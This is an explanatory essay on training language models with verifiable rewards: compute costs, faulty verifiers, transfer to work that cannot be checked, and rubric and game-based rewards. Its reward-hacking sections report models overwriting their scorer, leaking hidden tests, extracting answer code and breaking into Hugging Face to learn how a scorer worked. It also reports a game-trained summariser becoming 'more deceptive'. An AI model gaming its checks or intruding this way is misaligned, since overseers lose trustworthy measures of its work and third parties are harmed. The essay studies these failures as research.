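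Companies could afford the early increases in computing for reinforcement learning because they started from so little. Khatri and colleagues note that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much computing as its pre-training. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would have raised the total training computing by about a third, but ten thousand times as much would have required 375 times the computing of pre-training, which no company could pay for. Ord therefore expects most further gains from this kind of training to come from longer reasoning, which a company has to pay for again with every answer it sells.

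Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast, so inference costs that look high at first may not stay high. It also says that data on how reinforcement learning scales is limited. That seems a fair objection to the 10,000-fold figure, which Ord inferred from benchmark charts for a couple of OpenAI's models.

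There is also a gap between Ord's two arguments, because low efficiency alone makes the curve start later but not flatter. If reinforcement learning were always 10,000 times less efficient than pre-training, every gain would take 10,000 times as much compute, but the tenth gain would be no harder to get, relative to the first, than it is in pre-training. For efficiency to explain a flatter curve, it has to get worse as training goes on. That may well happen, because better models attempt longer tasks, so each verdict has to cover more tokens.

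Some bits are also more useful than others. Much of what a model learns in pre-training concerns wording and trivia, whereas a verdict shows directly whether the model's reasoning worked. Developers can also try to get more out of each attempt. For example, *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) weighted correct solutions according to how the model's uncertainty rose and fell along the way. On a very small model, this added 1.9 points over weighting them equally. The gain is small, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.4 points, but it required no new problems.

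Ord's argument gives a good reason to doubt that the computing used for reinforcement learning can keep growing as fast as it did when it was a small part of the cost of training. OpenAI increased this computing more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3, according to Khatri and colleagues, and a few more increases of that size would make it the largest cost of training. The argument doesn't show that progress must stop, and the best models' scores kept rising for at least a year after Ord made it.

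### Training the verifier as well

A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show where a solution went wrong. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, tried to train a model to point out the error. A model often can't find the flaw in its own solution, but it does much better when it can compare the solution with a correct one. So they gave one copy of the model the correct solution and had it write criticism, then trained a second copy to produce the same criticism without seeing the correct solution.

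Next they used this trained critic to help train the model that solves the problems. The solver wrote an answer, received criticism, revised the answer, and earned a reward only if the final version matched the answer key. The standard for earning the reward was therefore unchanged, but the criticism probably led to more successes on problems that the solver would otherwise have failed every time.

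The solver was a version of Qwen3-8B that had already gone through RLVR until it stopped improving. Wu and Raghunathan grouped the test problems by how often the original Qwen3-8B solved them. The "hard" problems had pass rates above zero but below 20%, and the original model had failed all 32 attempts at each of the "hardest" problems.

| Solver | Hard, first attempt | Hardest, first attempt |
|---|---|---|
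| After RLVR levelled off | 36.7% | 10.7% |
| After one round with the trained critic | 47.7% | 14.7% |

These scores are for the solver working without the critic, so it had learned something it could use on its first attempt. Continuing ordinary RLVR for the same number of steps added nothing. When the critic was also present during the test and could prompt up to 20 revisions, the solver reached 27.3% on the hardest problems, compared with 16.1% for the solver that had continued with ordinary RLVR.

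The method needs full reference solutions, which are scarcer than final answers, but most of the improvement remained without them. When the solver criticised its own work during training, first-attempt accuracy on the two groups combined rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% when it used the trained critic. The extra practice at revising seems to explain more of the first-attempt gain than the quality of the criticism does.

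This is good evidence that a plateau in ordinary RLVR need not be the limit of what a model can learn from the same problems. It is less clear how widely this holds, because the test used one small Qwen model and about 150 problems in each group. A better version of ordinary RLVR might also have closed some of the gap, since Khatri and colleagues had already moved a plateau by nine points by changing the number format. Wu and Raghunathan suggest that better critics and better solvers could keep improving each other, but they ran only one round, so their result doesn't show how large a second gain would be compared with the first.

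## What happens when the automatic check is wrong?

Any mistake in Wu and Raghunathan's answer key would have gone straight into the training. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on every attempt that the verifier accepts. Let *p* be the model's pass rate on a problem and *a* the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. Let *f* be the share of wrong answers that it lets through, called false accepts. The share of kept answers that are correct is then

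*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts at a problem with a 30% pass rate, it keeps 300 correct answers and 35 wrong ones, so about 90% of the training data is correct. At a 1% pass rate, it keeps 10 correct answers and about 50 wrong ones, so only about 17% is correct.

| Pass rate | Correct share if *f* = 5% | If *f* = 1% | If *f* = 0.1% |
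|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

The share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts has to stay well below the share of the model's answers that are correct, so problems the model almost never solves need a far better verifier than easy ones. But Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, expect programming tests to become less thorough and less reliable as problems get harder.

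Wrong rejections do less harm to this kind of data. If *f* is zero, every kept answer is correct, so the model isn't trained on wrong answers no matter how many correct ones the verifier rejects. If the verifier rejects half of the correct answers, the company has to generate twice as many attempts to keep the same number, which is expensive on a hard problem.

### Random errors and repeatable ones

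The 17% figure is less worrying if the false accepts are random, because each round of filtering multiplies the odds of a correct answer by *a*/*f*, which is 20 in this example. A model that perfectly imitated its kept answers would go from 1% correct to 17% after one round, 80% after two and 99% after three.

Now suppose that the wrong answers that pass all use the same trick, and that the verifier always accepts it. After the first round, 83% of the model's attempts use the trick. The share of correct answers stays at 17% in every later round. An audit before training would have found a 5% false-accept rate in both cases.

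GRPO also learns from rejected answers, which makes it more tolerant of random errors. Rad and colleagues showed, in a simplified model, that the direction of learning depends on *a* − *f*. If the difference is positive, training gradually drives out wrong answers, and errors only slow the process. If it is negative, training drives out correct answers. In the example above, the difference is 0.95 at every pass rate. The same pattern held when they trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python. False accepts still seem to do more harm than wrong rejections. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a model scored 20.8 when the check made no errors. With *a* − *f* at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were false accepts.

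Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of attempts. With 20% of groups reversed, the average score late in training was within one point of the error-free run, though the margin of error allowed a loss of nearly three. They redrew the errors each time a problem was used, so no wrong answer could pass reliably. In another test, a small language model predicted whether code would pass its tests instead of running them, and the best score was only 0.704, compared with 0.900 when the tests were run. That was a single run, but the errors of such a model follow patterns that training can exploit.

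### How often real verifiers err

Programming benchmarks use the same kind of tests that companies use in training, so audits of the benchmarks give a rough idea of how reliable those tests are. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of that benchmark's 500 problems, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the description. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the flawed problems make up at least 16% of the 500.

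Most of these flaws make the tests reject correct solutions. In one problem, the task is to make a diagramming tool read the type labels in Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution fails if it uses any other name. Another problem's description covers one bug, but its tests check fixes for three.

OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find many false accepts, where the tests pass bad code and the problem looks solved. Finding those requires a direct search, and *Checking the Checkers* cites one. In that search, an automated attacker allowed repeated attempts got a fix known to be wrong past the tests on 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks.

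OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents judged 27.4% of its 731 public tasks to be broken, while experienced engineers put the figure at 34.1%. The engineers named weak tests, which can accept an incomplete fix, as the main problem in 9.4% of all 731 tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

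The best models had nevertheless passed 80.3% of these tasks. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, at least one task in ten was both broken and passed. Some of those passes were probably incomplete fixes or lucky guesses at what the tests required, and others may have come from copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' histories.

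Overly strict tests can reward memory over skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible as written. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the problem statement didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Training on such tests would reward the model for knowing how somebody else had fixed the bug.

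In mathematics, a wrong answer key makes the check reject the correct answer and accept a particular wrong one. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every FrontierMath problem before release, and Epoch AI estimated from a second review of a sample that about 1 in 20 had errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems by fixing 135 and removing 12, which left 338.

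Even with a correct answer key, the software has to recognise when two answers are equal. A checker might reject 12/36 when the answer in the key is 1/3. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of a mathematics training set in which more than 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected were correct. Rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers, but *Checking the Checkers* describes one that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

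### Reward hacking

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more common, so a model can learn to exploit a faulty verifier without planning to cheat at the outset. Suppose a model is learning to write sorting programs and, once in a thousand attempts, writes one that returns the right output only for the lists in the tests. If that program passes, GRPO reinforces it exactly as it would a correct one. The effect is greatest on hard problems, because an exploit there will usually be the only success in its group of attempts, and GRPO reinforces a lone success most strongly.

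*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested the effect of deliberately faulty verifiers on arithmetic tasks. After training with a sound verifier, the model got 85.6% of answers right on the first attempt. With a verifier that also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", it got 0.6% right. With one that accepted wrong answers opening with "Certainly", it got 64.3% right. When a loophole worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it, because doing so earned too little reward. How much accuracy fell depended on how much reward the loophole earned and how often the model already produced such answers at the start of training. The verifier's overall error rate did not predict the outcome well.

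Some of the worst results come from tasks where the model can alter the verifier itself. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which Phi-4-mini, a small model, could overwrite the program that scored its code. Its early attempts at hacking failed and it went back to ordinary solutions, but it later resumed hacking and succeeded. By the end, 99.9% of its attempts exploited this access, and only 1.2% of its first attempts at a problem were correct. The model was most likely to resume hacking when ordinary solutions seldom earned a reward.

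Hacking can also pass from one model to another. In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned six models on example solutions, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the models began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. So a company that trains smaller models on a stronger model's accepted solutions, as DeepSeek did with R1, has to check those solutions with a better test than the one they already passed.

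A faulty test doesn't always lead to reward hacking. One study trained a model on short Python problems whose tests were known to let some wrong programs through. The faulty tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 training steps. The model apparently found no trick it could repeat. Nearly all of this research used small models, and a stronger model may find tricks that these could not.

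Evaluations of frontier models already have to deal with this. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended mostly on how it scored these attempts:

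| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. Even at the fast pace of one doubling every 89 days, that gap is over a year of progress. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and judged from other benchmarks that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

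### What the remedies cost and miss

Hiding the tests is the easiest protection, because a model that can't read them can't copy the expected outputs into its program. Reinforcement learning still leaks information about hidden tests, since each verdict shows whether an attempt passed, and over thousands of attempts training can settle on whatever passes. The tests also have to be fair. SWE-bench Verified hid its tests, but a model still had to guess the name `get_annotation` to pass one of them.

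Writing more tests closes some gaps. When researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, an older set of programming problems, by a factor of 80, models' scores fell by up to 19% to 29%, depending on the number of attempts. But when a language model wrote tests to repair faulty tasks, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the known correct fix. Rejecting correct work is usually a better error than accepting faulty work, though a model training on the task can then learn nothing from it. Running each repair against the known fix catches these defects. One repair process that included this check fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60 in total, so repair can be cheap once someone has found the fault.

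A second verifier helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If each lets through 5% of wrong answers, the two together let through 0.25%. When 1% of the answers being checked are correct, adding the second verifier raises the share of kept answers that are correct from 17% to 80%. If each also rejects 10% of correct answers, the pair rejects 19% of them. Independence is hard to get in practice. Two test suites written from the same vague description will probably miss the same cases, and *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading models acting as judges were worth only about two independent votes.

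Human audit is slow and expensive, but it can catch faults in the task itself, such as a missing requirement, that more testing would not reveal. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems, which is about 5,100 reviews for 500 usable tasks. The later audit assigned at least six engineers to each of 138 problems and still found most of them flawed. Flawed problems also got through FrontierMath's peer review. People can review every problem in a benchmark, but not the millions that a long training run may use. For those, they can audit a sample, or only the problems that a cheaper check flags. Models are becoming useful for that initial check, as they were in the FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro reviews.

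Formal proof comes closest to ensuring that a check never accepts wrong work, but a proof checker such as Lean can't verify that the formal statement covers everything its author meant. If the statement for a sorting program covered only the order of the output, a program that always returned an empty list would pass. For a payroll system or a web shop, a complete statement would have to cover thousands of requirements, many of which the customer has never put into words.

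Even in mathematics, ordinary notation can change meaning when it is translated into Lean. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean gives 0 whenever the true result would be negative, so 2 − 3 = 0. The statement that (*a* − *b*) + *b* always equals *a* looks true but is therefore false for these numbers. An audit of five Lean benchmarks, also cited in *Checking the Checkers*, produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were true for trivial reasons, statements that nobody could prove, and faults in the surrounding software that let a submission pass improperly.

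For its benchmark of 68 Erdős problems, Epoch AI had AI write the formal statements for the 18 that had none. The statements passed Epoch's first review, but Epoch acknowledged that its staff were not Lean experts and that errors might remain. It checks the proofs with Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers that is designed to withstand deliberate attempts to cheat. This moves the risk of error from the proof to the statement, which is usually much shorter and so easier for a person to read.

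### Is checking really easier than solving?

The approach relies on checking being easier than solving. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that this is not true in general. He says the intuition comes from NP, a class made up, roughly, of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it isn't surprising that checking them is often easier than solving them.

His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops, which anyone can do with one line of code. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it stops. Cook's pair of 1,000-digit primes can also serve as a counterexample. Multiplying them is easy, but someone who receives only the product has no practical way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

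One reply is that the person checking doesn't have to accept every correct answer. If a program might run forever, they can ask for one that obviously stops, or for a proof that it stops. The product is easy to check when the two primes are attached. In the formula, this approach lowers *a* to bring *f* close to zero. That is usually a good tradeoff for training, provided the model can still produce some answers that are easy to check.

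Wentworth attributes the trouble to adversarial pressure. A verifier that works on ordinary answers may fail on answers selected because they get past it, and an answer can look obviously correct but contain a hidden flaw. The "python" experiment suggests he is right about training, because the model became steadily better at producing the answers that the verifier got wrong.

Wentworth's critics respond that a flaw is much easier to confirm than to find. Finding a security hole in a large program may take weeks, but a programmer can usually confirm it quickly once somebody points it out. A second AI system could therefore search for flaws and leave people to check its claims. But a customer wants to know that no serious flaws remain, and a list of confirmed flaws can't show that. Wentworth adds that people would rarely notice when checking had failed, so the lack of well-known examples is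 only weak evidence that such failures are rare.

Both sides have a point, but their disagreement matters less for mathematics than for programming. A mathematician can accept only a Lean proof of a short statement. Most software has no short statement of what it should do, and it must handle inputs that nobody has thought of yet. Companies can therefore safely train on only some of the programming tasks that have tests. The number of safe tasks will grow only as fast as people write better specifications and find loopholes in the existing checks before models do.

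## Do the gains reach work that cannot be checked automatically?

The strong claim holds only if the gains also reach work that has no verifier. Either the skills that models learn on checked tasks must carry over to that work, or developers must find a substitute for the verifier and train models on that work directly.

### Mathematics training, tested elsewhere

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter base model on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They fine-tuned some copies on a larger model's correct solutions and trained another with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, rewarding correct final answers. They then measured accuracy on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as programming and medical questions, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following formatting instructions.

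| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The published average for reinforcement on other reasoning is 60.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Training by imitation improved the model's mathematics but damaged many of its other abilities. A second imitation model, trained on solutions without long reasoning, also did worse on the easy tasks, where its score fell to 29.0. Reinforcement learning seems to have done less damage because it changed the model less. When the researchers asked for a resignation email, the reinforcement-trained model's ranking of possible tokens differed from the base model's at only 14 tokens. The imitation model's ranking differed at 158, many of them words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" that belong in a mathematics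 solution.

The result is good evidence that RLVR can leave other abilities intact, but weaker evidence that it improves them. One test, which involves answering questions about a conversation, accounts for about 60% of the gain on the easy tasks, while the instruction-following score rose only from 69.2 to 70.0. The imitation models learned from another model's solutions, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a model imitates its own, as in STaR. No test measured the quality of the resignation email.

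Other studies found less transfer. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), 100 steps of mathematics training raised accuracy by 1.74 points on related tasks and lowered it by 0.31 points on unrelated ones, and the gap widened as training continued. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) cites a study in which mathematics training improved performance on logic puzzles by 13.35% but reduced it on programming by 3.23%. It is also uncertain whether RLVR has an advantage over imitation outside mathematics, since *LUMOS* (2026) found no clear benefit on two programming benchmarks.

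Transfer also depends on which subject a model is trained on and which it is tested on. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculated guaranteed minimum accuracies for models trained on one of four subjects and tested on another. In nine of the twelve pairings, the guaranteed minimum was higher than the base model's. Mathematics was the most useful subject to train on, and training on database queries was the least useful preparation for mathematics. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that training on other subjects disrupted mathematics and science more than puzzles and logic.

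### From mathematics to conversation

All those tests had right answers. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also tested open-ended conversation, and varied the training prompts and the reward separately. Each run trained a 4-billion-parameter base model on 5,000 prompts with the same algorithm. The reward came either from a verifier or from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to predict which answers people will like. The chat score is the share of answers that another language model preferred to a reference answer, corrected for length.

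| Training | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics prompts, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics prompts, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier clearly improved conversation, but only about half as much as training on conversation did. More checkable data would probably not have closed the gap, since a model that other researchers trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions, from many subjects, scored 30.3 on chat.

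The last row is surprising because chat training never used right answers, yet it improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training with the verifier did. Most of that improvement came within the first 1,000 prompts. This fits Yue and colleagues' view that short training runs mostly draw out abilities the base model already has. If so, some apparent transfer may be two kinds of training drawing out the same ability. Training with the verifier still did slightly better on the hardest problems, scoring 14.3% on recent AIME competitions compared with 11.7% for chat training. That difference may matter more for frontier models, because the problems they still fail are all hard.

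The chat scores depend heavily on the judge. When Yin and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge the same answers, the chat-trained model's score fell from 61.2 to 21.9 and the mathematics-trained model's from 29.9 to 8.9. The order stayed the same, so the comparison between training methods is more reliable than any single score. The base model, which started at 4.3, had never been trained to hold a conversation, so part of the rise probably comes from learning to give a complete answer.

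Training a model on mathematics can make its writing worse. In *From RLVR to RLSVR*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics through a self-play game, then had GPT-4o compare its writing with the original model's. The trained model won 40.9% of the comparisons on stories and 42% to 46% on summaries. A model trained on summaries instead won 59.1% of the comparisons on stories, so training on one kind of writing helped with another more than training on mathematics did.

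Gains from training on a narrow task may carry over better when the task is closer to writing. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) trained models on word association, and the largest, with 8 billion parameters, improved on 20 of 23 measures of creativity. All three model sizes improved at writing stories and understanding humour. But the smallest model's vocabulary score halved on one test, a loss of variety that RLVR can also cause in mathematics. A language model also did some of the grading.

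### Work habits

Long tasks require skills that have little to do with the subject, such as remembering the original request and checking the result before stopping. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. Programs graded the finished work, and none of the tasks involved software engineering. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro still rose by 5.8 points. It ran formal tests nearly twice as often as before, and its fixes added fewer lines of code. The researchers think it learned to keep track of goals and verify its work, and they hypothesize that this came from the structure of the office tasks.

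Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, found something similar within programming. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 tasks. A solution earned partial credit for the requirements it met (0.25 for 3 of 12), but zero if it broke anything that had worked before. Scores rose on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 points. Before this training, the model's failed solutions on one of them had typically passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, so it had a lot to gain from completing them. The 20-point rise was on a benchmark of very long projects, where the model completed one of 20 before the training and five after.

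In a third experiment, reported in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), training in a simulated customer-support company raised a model's score on a separate retail benchmark by 7.4%. The training also improved the model's performance on varied office and technical tasks unrelated to customer support.

These results are some of the more encouraging for the strong claim, because the models were larger and the habits would be useful in almost any job. But all three experiments come from Surge AI, which supplies training tasks to AI companies, so independent replication matters. The tests also had automatic graders. Rereading its instructions will probably help a model write a better business plan, but the experiments don't show that it will help the model decide which business to pursue.

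### Progress in frontier models

In programming, models' scores rose rapidly on SWE-bench Verified, where software tests grade the answers. In mathematics, frontier models have also written ordinary-language proofs, which software cannot grade, for the olympiad and First Proof. These proofs are evidence that the gains extend beyond work that can be checked automatically, but not very far beyond it, because a proof uses much of the same knowledge as a problem with a numerical answer, and experts can usually agree on whether it works.

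*Rewarding Creativity* (2026) notes that human readers of creative writing agree little with one another, and that general-purpose language models can be unreliable and biased judges. A higher writing score can therefore reflect better writing or a judge with different tastes. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) still described fluent but low-quality text, often called "AI slop", as the typical product of models optimised without a verifier. This is an expert assessment, not a measured trend, so it supports the view that writing has lagged behind programming but does not show by how much.

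Professional work can be only partly checked automatically. A program can check whether a spreadsheet adds up or a meeting is in the calendar, as in the office tasks that Ritchie and colleagues used. A high score on such tasks shows that the model can produce the parts of the work that a program can check. Somebody would still have to ask the client whether the advice was useful.

### Scoring against written criteria

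The most direct substitute for a verifier is a marking scheme. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each prompt comes with its own list of criteria, and the reward combines the results according to their weights. In its simplest form, it is

reward = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

where *c* is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the criterion's weight. RLVR is the case with a single criterion, that the answer is correct.

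Suppose a pharmacist writes three criteria for an answer about a medicine. The answer should give the right dose (weight 5), warn against alcohol (weight 4) and use plain language (weight 1). An answer that gives the right dose in plain language but omits the warning scores 6 out of 10. A language model usually decides whether the answer meets each criterion, which is easier than judging the quality of the whole answer.

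The pharmacist's list and the model that applies it together replace the verifier, and either can be wrong. If the list omits a dangerous interaction with another drug, an answer earns no credit for mentioning it. A model in training can also learn to include a sentence for every likely criterion, whether or not the patient needs it. *Aligning Autoresearch* warns more generally that what a learned reward can recognise is limited by the people whose preferences trained it, because preferences from non-experts can't certify expert work. It also calls long-windedness a classic result of optimising an imperfect reward.

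Written criteria can also improve training where a verifier exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes criteria that penalise bad reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is right, which an answer key can't do. It also reports that combining verifiers for closed problems with criteria for open ones worked better than using either alone.

### Using another model's probabilities

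Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, did without criteria. A second language model reads the answer and calculates how probable it would have found each token. If *q* is that probability and the answer has *T* tokens, the average reward is

reward = (log *q*₁ + log *q*₂ + … + log *q*ₜ) / *T*

In their example, a thoughtful answer averaged −0.6 and an empty one −3.4, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 55% and 3%.

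Trained this way, small models beat their starting versions in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons, as judged by two language models. Some of this gain did not come from the scoring model's knowledge. For one model, a scorer with random weights produced a win rate of 55.8%, compared with 70.0% for the best real scorer. Another trained model won 44% of its comparisons with a version trained on preference labels. The researchers describe it as matching that version, although it won less than half the time.

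The method rewards answers that the second model rates as likely, and a likely answer can be wrong. In one of the samples that Gorbett and Shirazi chose to show their method's strengths, the model is asked whether Facebook changed its name. It answers "No", then says that the company is now known as Meta. The scoring model may also give an original idea a low probability because it is original. The researchers acknowledge that a model could drift towards the scoring model's style over long training, which they didn't test. Their models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a frontier model would have no stronger model to score its answers.

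### Turning the task into a game

Wang and colleagues propose a method that hides a fact software can check. Five copies of a model each receive a long report, but one copy, the spy, gets a version with a fifth of the text masked. All five write summaries, read one another's, and vote on which copy had the incomplete report. The software can check the votes because it chose the spy.

Voters earn a reward for identifying the spy, and writers lose reward when they get votes. Suppose the spy gets three votes and the other four writers get half a vote each on average. The spy's reward is −(3 − 0.5) = −2.5 times a constant, and the other four share +2.5 times that constant. A further term gives more reward to whichever of those four got the fewest votes. To do well, a writer has to write a summary that looks better informed than the others.

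The results are promising for such an indirect reward. Ten PhD students preferred stories from the game-trained 4-billion-parameter model to those from its untrained version in 80% to 85% of comparisons. The game-trained model also won about 48% to 49% of comparisons against a model trained on GPT-4o's scores for written criteria. It did slightly better on novelty and emotion and worse on coherence and consistency. GPT-4o judged these comparisons too, which may have favoured the model it had helped to train. Its scores for the training had cost about $900, whereas the game needed no outside judge.

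The vote replaces the verifier, so the game depends on voters who can tell good work from bad. When the researchers applied the game to mathematics but stopped training the voters, the score on MATH-500 rose from 68.2% to only 72.3%, compared with 79.5% when voters and writers both kept improving. Voters also judge whether a summary looks suspicious, which is a narrower test than quality. A complete but dull summary might attract no suspicion, and a spy can succeed by inventing plausible details to replace the information it lacks. Wang and colleagues describe the training as encouraging outputs that are both better and "more deceptive". Since one network learns to play both roles, it could learn to make things up when it lacks information, which is a serious fault in a summary.

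### Expectations of transfer

The chat results support Dario Amodei's belief that models already generalise from checked tasks to unchecked ones. But those gains levelled off, which supports his one fundamental doubt, about work that is hard to verify. The surprising transfer from office work to software also suggests a plausible mechanism for broad progress, since much professional work may depend less on taste or genius than on keeping track of what the client asked for.

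Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the problem is more fundamental than the reward. He has long argued that systems trained mainly on text lack the model of the physical world they would need to plan and reason as people do. None of the transfer experiments tests this directly, because they all use only text, images of text or software. Even if he is right, these systems would still be useful to businesses, since so much office work uses the same materials.

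Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks do badly on cases unlike those they trained on, and need to be combined with software that follows explicit rules. The model that became worse at stories after mathematics training fits his view. The success of RLVR also partly fits it, because Lean and test suites are software of that kind. The transfer from office tasks to programming fits less well, though the two may be more alike than they look, since both involve reading instructions, handling files and using tools.

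The disagreement is partly about how different a new task must be from the training tasks before success on it counts as general ability. Testing the strong claim would require comparing a frontier model with and without RLVR, including on work that experts grade blind. The published comparisons use much smaller models or automatic graders.

### How much of one job can software check?

Most jobs include some work that can be checked automatically and some that cannot. Ritchie and colleagues describe the task of reviewing a company's software subscriptions and recommending which to renew, renegotiate or cancel. Suppose this takes an employee 40 hours (all hours here are invented for illustration), divided as follows.

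| Step | Hours | Can software check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Find the contracts and spending records | 4 | Partly: it can compare totals, but not rule out missing records |
| Settle the budget, usage limits and notice periods | 3 | Partly: the contracts give notice periods, but managers choose the limits |
| List subscriptions and renewal dates | 6 | Yes, against the contracts |
| Collect usage figures | 7 | Yes, against each tool's records |
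| Convert prices to a common basis | 4 | Yes |
| Flag tools that fall below the limits | 4 | Yes, once the limits are set |
| Investigate exceptions | 6 | Mostly no |
| Recommend what to do | 6 | No, the result appears months later |

Software can fully check 21 of the review's 40 hours of work and partly check another 7. If AI did the fully checkable work ten times as fast, the review would take 21.1 hours, a little over half the original time. If AI also did the partly checkable work at that speed, the review would take 14.8 hours, 12 of them spent on work that software cannot check.

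Even a checkable step can pass its check and give a misleading result. A list of subscriptions may match the finance records but omit the ones that employees paid for on their own cards. Converting every contract to a monthly price may be arithmetically correct but hide the fact that an annual contract renews next week. Cancelling a cheap, rarely used tool may meet the budget but break another tool that depends on it. Much of an experienced employee's job is to notice such problems.

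A model can be trained on parts of the job that cannot be checked automatically in a real company. The designer of a simulated company can put a subscription on an employee's card and make one tool depend on another, then program the grading software to check whether the model finds both. With enough simulated companies, a model could practise investigating exceptions and even making recommendations. However, the grade would be only as good as the designer's idea of the right decision, and a real company would still have no automatic way to tell whether the model had decided correctly.

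## Does better programming speed up AI research itself?

In the research loop, models that program well help researchers build better models, which program even better. This is plausible because AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers. To test a new training formula, a researcher writes the code, tries it on a small model, fixes the bugs, compares the scores with the old formula's and repeats the test on a larger model. A good programming model can do much of this work.

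Programming is only part of AI research. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), both of Meta, argue that there is much more to AI research than coding. They list activities such as finding a problem worth solving, building a benchmark for it, inventing a method, designing and running experiments, and working out why the method failed. They say researchers took many wrong turns on the way to advances such as RLVR. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* adds jobs that outsiders rarely see, such as scaling up a small experimental model to production size and searching for new sources of training data.

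### Which parts of research can software score?

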